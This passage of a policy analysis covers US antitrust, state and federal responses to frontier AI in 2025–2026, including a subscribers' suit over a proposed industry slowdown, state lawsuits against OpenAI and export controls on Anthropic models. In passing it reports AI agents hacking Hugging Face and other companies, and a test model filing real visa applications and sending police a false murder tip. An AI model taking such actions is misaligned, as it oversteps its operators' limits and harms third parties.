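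Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, though he later limited default contracts to one year. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

### Why safety is a poor defence

Antitrust law can also restrict efforts to make AI safer, because an agreement among rival developers to be more careful is still an agreement among competitors. The leading case involved the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had about 69,000 members. Its ethics rule forbade them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work on bridges and buildings, and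 that people could die.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had already settled "whether competition is good or bad", so judges applying the rule of reason could consider only an agreement's effect on competition. He said an exception for dangerous goods and services would in effect repeal the Sherman Act. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but worried that the reasoning left too little room for honest professional rules.

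The courts have reason to be wary of safety arguments. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the companies could not claim the protection that antitrust law gives to lobbying the government.

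Companies can still cooperate on safety. For example, a shared testing standard may help buyers compare products, which counts as a benefit to competition. But the main argument for slowing AI is that it would protect the public, including people who never buy a chatbot, and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes that argument very hard to use as an antitrust defence.

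| What AI developers might do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several companies ask Congress to slow everyone down | Protected as lobbying |
| Share details of attacks that get past their safeguards | Low risk if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| Write common safety tests | Usually lawful, unless they use the tests to keep smaller rivals out |
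| Agree not to release a model until it passes those tests | Uncertain |
| Agree to limit training or postpone releases | High risk, and perhaps illegal in itself |

Companies have also lost much of the official guidance on where these lines fall. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, and the Biden administration withdrew them as out of date just before leaving office. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

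The agencies also withdrew a 1993 statement that described safe ways for health care companies to exchange information. Other industries had followed it too. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* argues that the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, a data service for meat producers, shows the need for a replacement. The department had accused Agri Stats of spreading sensitive data that helped producers raise prices and cut output. Companies in other industries must now infer from a settlement what the agencies used to explain in advance. Crypto exchanges were in a similar position under Gensler.

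Several groups have asked the agencies to cover AI in the new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants explicit safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. A former FTC general counsel, writing for the Mercatus Center, wants more certainty for safety testing and common standards. These proposals wouldn't necessarily help companies that want to agree on a slower pace of development.

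### The subscribers' suit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed such an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up, and cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Under the proposal, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach a global arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

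Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. They seek triple damages and an injunction.

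The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their complaint is that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

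In most cases of this kind, plaintiffs struggle to find evidence of a secret agreement. In the lawsuit over the AI slowdown pact, they rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and they do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent.

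The public record is weaker evidence for the plaintiffs than it first appears. Praising a proposal does not commit a company to carrying it out, and Amodei had said that part of his plan could not go ahead without government support. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes that work as addressing safety issues. Joint safety tests would be much easier to defend than a joint schedule for releasing models.

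The subscribers would also have to show what they lost. Suppose 20 million people paid $20 a month and slower progress made each subscription worth 50 cents less. The loss would be $10 million a month, or $30 million after tripling. To prove that figure, the subscribers would need an expert to estimate how good the chatbots would otherwise have become. The suit may matter more as a deterrent, because lawyers at AI companies will now expect any public statement about coordination to appear in a complaint.

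Amodei later proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily towards them. Section 1 does not apply to steps that a company decides on independently.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need an exemption or legislation before starting work.

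The Trump administration reacted coldly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported Ferguson's view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was describing the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the administration, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks.

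Lawyers disagree about whether companies need new antitrust protection. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies, as he writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. They may be describing different kinds of cooperation, since sharing test results is fairly safe under current law but agreeing on a pace of development is not.

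The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One suggested the Justice Department could answer a specific proposal with a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. Another objected to the idea that existing law can balance safety against competition, because agencies would have to make trade-offs that they lack the expertise for and that the engineers' case arguably forbids. The answers were short and anonymous, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of what a court would decide.

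The public debate has mostly missed a serious weakness of an agency waiver, which is that it would not stop anyone else from suing. A business review letter has the same limit as an SEC no-action letter, so the subscribers could have brought the same case even if Amodei had obtained one first. Only Congress could reliably block private suits. It has already limited them for some joint research through a 1984 law, under which companies that register a research venture with the government face ordinary rather than triple damages, but that law does not cover an agreement to hold products back.

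### Whether antitrust cases could set rules for AI developers

The SEC could use settlements to tell crypto firms how to operate because securities law already contained detailed requirements for registration, custody and disclosure. The agency mainly announced that they applied. Antitrust law has no comparable requirements for running a business. A court that finds an antitrust violation designs a remedy to restore competition and has no obvious reason to require safety tests or incident reports.

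The Google order shows how detailed antitrust remedies can be, but it binds one company and deals with distribution and data. It also came almost five years after the suit began, whereas BlockFi's obligations took effect the day the SEC announced the case. A competing AI developer might sensibly copy Google's one-year limit on contracts, but a company without Google's market power has little legal reason to do so.

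The government can act faster through merger review, because a company that wants to complete a deal has a strong incentive to accept conditions. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that the merged company would not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. The FTC said the condition would prevent coordinated boycotts, but it also advanced one of the administration's political aims. An AI developer seeking approval for a large acquisition could face similar demands about how its models answer political questions. The president's control over both antitrust agencies makes such demands more likely. The condition would bind only that developer, and most AI developers could avoid it by not making acquisitions.

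Antitrust cases could most easily produce rules about what AI developers may say to one another. If the subscribers win or the companies settle, an injunction might bar the companies from discussing training schedules or release dates and require lawyers to attend safety meetings. Other developers would probably adopt the same limits, as crypto lenders did after BlockFi.

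## State laws, lawsuits and executive orders on AI

Antitrust law gives judges no obvious reason to require safety tests from AI developers, but some state legislatures have imposed duties on those companies. Congress has also passed some narrow laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The United States still has no general federal law on who must test a powerful model, who checks the results and what happens if the model causes harm.

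### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models. Colorado's act instead covers the use of software to make decisions about people.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Colorado AI act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties limited to those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers, defined in much the same way | Makers and users of software that strongly influences decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
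| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Tell people the software is in use; explain an unfavourable decision; let people correct their data and ask for human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that | Attorney general, under the state's consumer-protection law |
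| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety standards, then makes it unlawful to ignore them or make false statements about them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its safety framework called for. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. A large developer in California can no longer avoid deception claims by publishing nothing, but it can still write its framework loosely.

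New York's version goes further by setting up an office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules for developers. The state could then add detail through rules open to public comment rather than through enforcement cases.

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their software. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The legislature replaced the act in May, before it took effect. The new version drops the general duty of care but addresses how courts should divide fault between the software's maker and its user when someone sues under existing discrimination law.

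### The December 2025 order against state laws

The Trump administration wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the proposal came up again that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

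On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal without Congress. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and federal agencies to consider withholding some grants from states that kept them. It also asked the FTC to make the preemption claim that appears in the agency's draft statement on accuracy. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order could work only through lawsuits, money and pressure. Colorado is the clearest case where the order may have helped change a state law, but the state had been trying to soften its act since before the order. Because Colorado rewrote the act, no judge decided whether the original was lawful.

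The order was aimed at laws written for AI and did not affect the general consumer-protection statutes that every state has. These statutes resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, but many let the attorney general seek fines in a first case, which the FTC usually cannot do.

### State lawsuits against chatbot companies

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters. Bloomberg Government described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws.

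Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) in Highlands County on June 1. The suit also names Sam Altman personally. It contains ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 Florida users, the maximum would be $1 billion. The state also asked the court to declare ChatGPT's marketing and sale a public nuisance, stop OpenAI from calling the product safe, and bar the company from collecting children's data without parental consent, according to the privacy group EPIC.

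On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts and under its own consumer-protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Republican attorneys general brought seven of the cases, in Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and Arizona brought the eighth. Much of the pressure for state action therefore comes from the president's own party.

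The states mainly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then told the public it was safe. They also allege that the chatbot feeds users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks. Iowa says ChatGPT has coached people to commit suicide. Arizona says it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or the authorities. The complaints also cover the hacking incidents and accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

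The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. According to a Reuters report cited in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they have also asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Granting this request would mean regulating frontier AI under laws written for misleading advertisements. A judge who granted it would need a way to tell whether OpenAI had complied, and researchers have no agreed test for alignment. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because "reasonable" security was too vague to enforce, and "aligned with human values" is vaguer. The request is therefore unlikely to survive a trial in that form, though it may give the states something to trade in a settlement.

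The more ordinary claims have recently worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. A judge added $567 million in August 2026. That month Meta also agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion that covered claims from nearly every state. The settlement's child-safety measures bound only Meta, but Levy reports that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

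OpenAI is likely to argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects what its product writes and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. It also points to its age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders. Its spokesman said the company wanted policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Crypto exchanges made the same complaint about the SEC. The complaint is weak against the deception claims but stronger on design, where eight state courts could each reach a different view of which safeguards are good enough.

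More cases may follow, since forty-two states are investigating OpenAI. New York and California lead the inquiry, and New York's subpoena covers advertising, health data, efforts to keep users engaged and the treatment of children and older people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. After OpenAI's agents hacked other companies' systems, a group of states demanded that it stop the tests involved until it could show it was able to run them safely. Alabama also sent a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law, according to the state attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

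### Private suits and whether a chatbot is a product

Dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI too. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he got around its safeguards.

Many of these suits depend on whether a chatbot is legally a "product". If it is, a plaintiff can argue that the design was defective, often without proving that the company was negligent. If it is a service or a form of speech, the plaintiff usually has to prove negligence and may face a First Amendment defence. State consumer-protection suits mostly avoid this question because they concern what the company said and did in selling the chatbot.

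The leading ruling came in a Florida case against Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

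Courts can apply this line to age checks and parental controls. It is harder to apply when the alleged defect is that the model agrees with whatever a distressed person says, since that is both a design choice and the content of the conversation. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling in her case. Other developers learn even less from a private settlement than from an SEC or FTC consent order, because the terms are usually confidential.

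### The unpublished testing framework

Anyone can read a state's complaint against OpenAI, but the federal government has kept secret the framework it uses to review new models before release. In the October 2026 Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

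The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unusual hacking ability. The order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it then directed them to design a process through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold. The government would get access to such models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing.

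On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Under export law, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that cannot tell which users are foreign must withdraw the model from everyone to obey such a ban. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1.

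On June 26, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the government had requested this and called it "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a full launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

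That conclusion is persuasive about how the system works in practice, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose two models will treat a request as an instruction. The think tank's further claim that the president acted without explicit authority from Congress needs qualifying. Congress gave Commerce broad power over exports in 2018, and the disclaimer in the June order limited only the section it appeared in. But Congress wrote the export law to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and never set up a system for deciding when Americans may use a chatbot.

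The administration said on August 3 that it had finished its framework for evaluating AI models. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Five Democratic senators wrote to complain of an "unpredictable approach". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about the framework.

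### The September accord and the October mandate

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of several technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to put internal controls in place, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

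Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord's practical value will depend largely on whether the auditors' findings are shared with the public and not only with company boards.

Ten days later, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to be working on a practice form. None of the applications was processed. A model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

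The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement named no statute, deadline or penalty. It referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary accord they had just signed. Jay Clayton, now the government's AI czar and director of national intelligence, was one of the officials who delivered the message to Anthropic. He had chaired the SEC during its first wave of crypto cases.

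The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so gets past its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near-misses, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The visa applications look like an incident under that definition, but they would probably not count under California's SB 53, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. SB 53 is narrower, but its text sets a deadline and a maximum penalty.

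Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The task force makes this problem worse because one of its co-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose agency, the FTC, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. If companies expect their reports to reach FTC lawyers, they will be tempted to report late or say little.

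### How this pressure compares with enforcement

Regulation by enforcement gave crypto companies less warning than a rule would have. The federal government's recent AI measures have given developers even less warning and left outsiders with less to examine.

| Method | Warning beforehand | Public record | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Published proposal and comments | Proposal, comments and the agency's reasons | Yes, once the rule is final |
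| Agency or state lawsuit | Usually an investigation and a chance to respond | Complaint, court filings and rulings | A judge decides, usually before the company must change anything |
| Consent order | Negotiation with the company | The order and the agency's allegations | In practice none |
| Export controls on a model | None required | None required | Very limited |
| Testing framework | Three developers are known to have seen a draft | Unpublished | Hard to obtain, because taking part is formally voluntary |
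| September accord | The companies signed it | Published text | None, because it is not legally binding |
| Reporting mandate | A statement issued after the incidents | The statement, with no rule behind it | Unclear until the government punishes somebody |

Coinbase kept its exchange and its staking service running for the 20 months between the SEC's complaint and the dismissal. Anthropic lost its two best models at once and got them back after 19 days, too soon for most lawsuits to produce a ruling. The 2018 export law also exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. Anthropic could still have argued that the ban violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but those cases are harder to win. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

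Critics have objected to this approach in terms similar to those used against crypto enforcement. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order continues a style of government based on broad executive discretion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that Commerce was punishing Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

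The administration could answer that a dangerous model can cause harm long before a judge rules. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, and it says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether Commerce acted on evidence of danger or out of hostility to Anthropic. In a lawsuit, the government would have had to state its reasons and let Anthropic contest them.

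### Federal bills after the November 2026 elections

Congress had passed no general AI bill by early December 2026. In August the Center for American Progress described two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the most powerful models and the president's power to restrict them. The center wanted any restriction on a model to require public disclosure and be open to challenge in court, with a possible override by Congress.

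Both bills, like the CLARITY Act, will expire on January 3, 2027, if they do not pass first. Democrats will then control both chambers and can hold the hearings that critics of the testing framework have asked for. But to pass most bills, they will need 60 votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

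The hardest question will probably be whether a federal law replaces state laws or adds to them. The administration has sought a single national standard that would displace many state rules, and AI companies generally prefer one set of obligations to 50. State attorneys general from both parties have opposed giving up their powers. Even a federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act might not stop the states' suits against OpenAI, because the states brought them under consumer-protection laws that also apply to businesses outside AI.

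## Arguments for and against governing AI through existing law

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that consumer-protection and competition law already cover AI companies. They disagree about how far officials should stretch those laws and whether Congress should write a new one for AI.

### Enforcing existing law and waiting

Andrew Ferguson's case for restraint is mainly about timing. As Kim quotes him, he thought comprehensive rules "at the incipiency of a potential technological revolution would be foolish", and that the FTC should limit itself "for now" to enforcing existing law. *Where the FTC Stands on AI* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in early 2026 that the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in rulemaking. Mufarrige wants to pursue people who use AI to cheat. He considers it "inconsistent with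 the law and ordered liberty" to condemn a tool because somebody might misuse it, and he doesn't want the FTC to act as a "roving legislature".

The best argument for governing AI through existing law is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. The FTC's consumer rules have taken more than five years on average, so the agency would finish an AI rule long after companies had retired the models it was written for. A fraud case can start immediately, without agreement on a definition of AI. Congress has also punished the FTC for overreach before. When the agency planned in 1978 to restrict television advertising to children, a Washington Post editorial mocked it as a "national nanny", according to Techdirt, and Congress cut back its powers.

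Ferguson has not always shown this restraint. The FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy sets out a theory that no case has tested. Curi reports that he has also echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. However, Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the agency no power to review a model before release.

### Lina Khan's broader reading

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 until January 2025, also starts from existing law but thinks it reaches much further. On September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development, she wrote on X that law enforcers can already charge companies "and their CEOs for creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) quotes the post, which also warned that talk of new legal regimes could become a distraction. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already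 apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) reports that she then wrote an op-ed headlined "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants".

Her most original argument relies on the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition and on a 1934 Supreme Court case about candy. R. F. Keppel & Brother sold penny candy to children in packs where a few pieces had a penny hidden in the wrapper. Competitors who considered this gambling lost business unless they copied it. The Court let the FTC ban the practice, although it was not a crime, because it pushed competitors towards a method they were "under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

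On Khan's reading, the FTC could charge an AI developer with an unfair method of competition if it won customers by skipping three months of safety testing and releasing first, and its competitors then felt they had to skip the tests too. The three-part injury test for unfair practices does not apply to unfair methods of competition, so the agency would not have to prove that a disaster was likely. This would avoid one of the FTC's biggest difficulties with dangers that have not yet caused harm.

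One problem with the theory is that developers have no consensus on how much testing is enough, whereas most people in 1934 already disapproved of selling gambling to children. In 1984 a federal appeals court rejected an FTC attempt to use the same power against ordinary business conduct, partly because the agency had no clear standard for what was unfair. The FTC might cite developers' published safety frameworks as evidence of a shared norm. Even if it won, it could not fine a first offender.

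Khan's theory may outlast her time at the agency. In September 2026, Mark Meador, the other remaining Republican commissioner, described an ambitious plan to use the same rarely invoked power, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. He may have quite different targets in mind.

Some people who want tough enforcement do not believe that AI is exceptionally dangerous. Wright reports that Alvaro Bedoya, one of the commissioners Trump dismissed, called the companies' warnings about human extinction a "hyperbolic strawman" and thought they were being used to justify a cartel.

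Khan doesn't think existing law is enough. In an October 4 interview, she said that "Congress needs to legislate", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She compared AI with railways, medicines and nuclear power. She seems to favor enforcing existing law now while Congress works on a better one.

### Unclear duties and overreach

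TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, agrees with Ferguson that the United States does not need a separate law of AI, but it objects to how the FTC applies existing law. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) wrote that the FTC's undefined authority hangs over the industry "like the sword of Damocles". In every FTC consumer-protection case about AI up to then, the company had settled before a judge could examine the legal theory. They call the result a "common law of consent decrees".

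Their evidence is fairly specific:

- A company that wants to know the FTC's position on AI must search more than 200 pages on the agency's website.
- The FTC presents its case against Rite Aid as an important one about AI, but the order never mentions AI.
- The complaint against DoNotPay accuses the company of "unfair or deceptive" practices without separating the two.
- In 2025 the FTC deleted several older blog posts about AI without explanation.

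Dunstan and colleagues accept that companies can learn much more from the FTC's deception cases than from its unfairness cases. The FTC accused Evolv Technologies of falsely claiming that its AI security scanners would detect all weapons, and IntelliVision of falsely claiming that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias. Another company can learn from either case that it needs evidence before making such a claim. Dunstan and colleagues think the Rytr case, which was about unfairness, did not separate unlawful conduct from legitimate generative AI.

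The App Association, a trade group also known as ACT, is more concerned with liability, which it argues should fall mainly on people who misuse a tool. It also argues that unclear guidelines make companies hesitate to build useful products, and it objects to "sweeping investigations and preemptive enforcement measures" because they bypass the legislature. Like TechFreedom, it has little objection to cases against companies that lie about what their AI can do.

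ACT made this argument in early 2025, and the FTC addressed part of it by cancelling the Rytr order that December. The principle behind the cancellation is much harder to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer who could be held responsible.

### The case for a statute

Supporters of a statute argue that lawsuits come after the harm and settle only one company's obligations. Devlin-Brown, Lauber and Andujar, lawyers at Covington, make the legal part of this case in *The Risk And Reward Of Federal Approach To AI Regulation* (2025). They think the FTC's powers give it "very little to go on" beyond consumer fraud, and that the Justice Department has no power to make rules for how companies develop AI models. They also doubt that lawsuits can deal with AI's technical features, because a court may not know whether to blame the model's developer or the business that deployed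 it, and the company may be unable to tell the government why a model behaved as it did.

This difficulty is smaller in deception cases, because the FTC can compare a company's promises with its records. It is serious in cases about whether safeguards were adequate, where a statute could at least state in advance which tests a developer must run and who must check them.

In Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI* (2026), Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner who was the SEC's general counsel during part of the crypto campaign, gives a reason not to wait for Congress: "It's very difficult to get prospective legislation." Grain futures law followed the First World War, securities law followed the Depression, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis.

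Khan's examples only partly support Berkovitz's point. Congress tightened drug regulation in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, but it set up licensing for private nuclear reactors in 1954, before any commercial plant existed. Congress had already seen what nuclear weapons could do, so the 1954 law is not a clear example of acting before a disaster.

### A published comparison with crypto

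Devlin-Brown and colleagues also compare AI with crypto. They argue that a lack of new rules does not protect a young industry, because officials will apply old rules that fit badly: "Just ask the cryptocurrency industry." They say the SEC, CFTC and Justice Department policed crypto with laws designed for other assets, and that the industry was "hampered, not helped".

Two of their warnings have proved accurate. They expected state attorneys general to use general consumer laws against AI companies, as 42 had done against social media, and by October 2026 nine states had sued OpenAI. They also wrote that the president's national security powers left much "to the whim of the executive branch", and 16 months later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

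Their account of the harm to crypto is less convincing. Enforcement lowered the prices of the tokens the SEC named and moved some trading abroad, but the evidence that it drove developers out of the country is weak. They also wrote before the SEC dropped its cases, so they could not consider how quickly a new administration might reverse an enforcement policy.

Those who want Congress to pass an AI statute also disagree widely about what it should do. Devlin-Brown and colleagues give the Communications Decency Act, which protected websites from liability for what their users posted, as their successful example. A law like that would give AI companies certainty by limiting lawsuits against them. Khan's comparison with medicines and nuclear power implies a nearly opposite law, with licences and inspections.

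A statute can also be unclear. Devlin-Brown and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for leaving companies unsure whether its strictest duties apply to them and whether they can comply. Crypto exchanges made almost the same complaint about American securities law.

### Testing the arguments

On fair notice, the record supports using existing law for false claims and a rule or statute for safeguards. Judges rejected the fair notice defence each time they ruled on it in the SEC's main token cases, and Wyndham lost a similar argument over data security. Existing law passes the test courts apply because a company only has to have been able to foresee trouble, even if it could not have known what to do. But a court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the agency had not specified what reasonable security meant.

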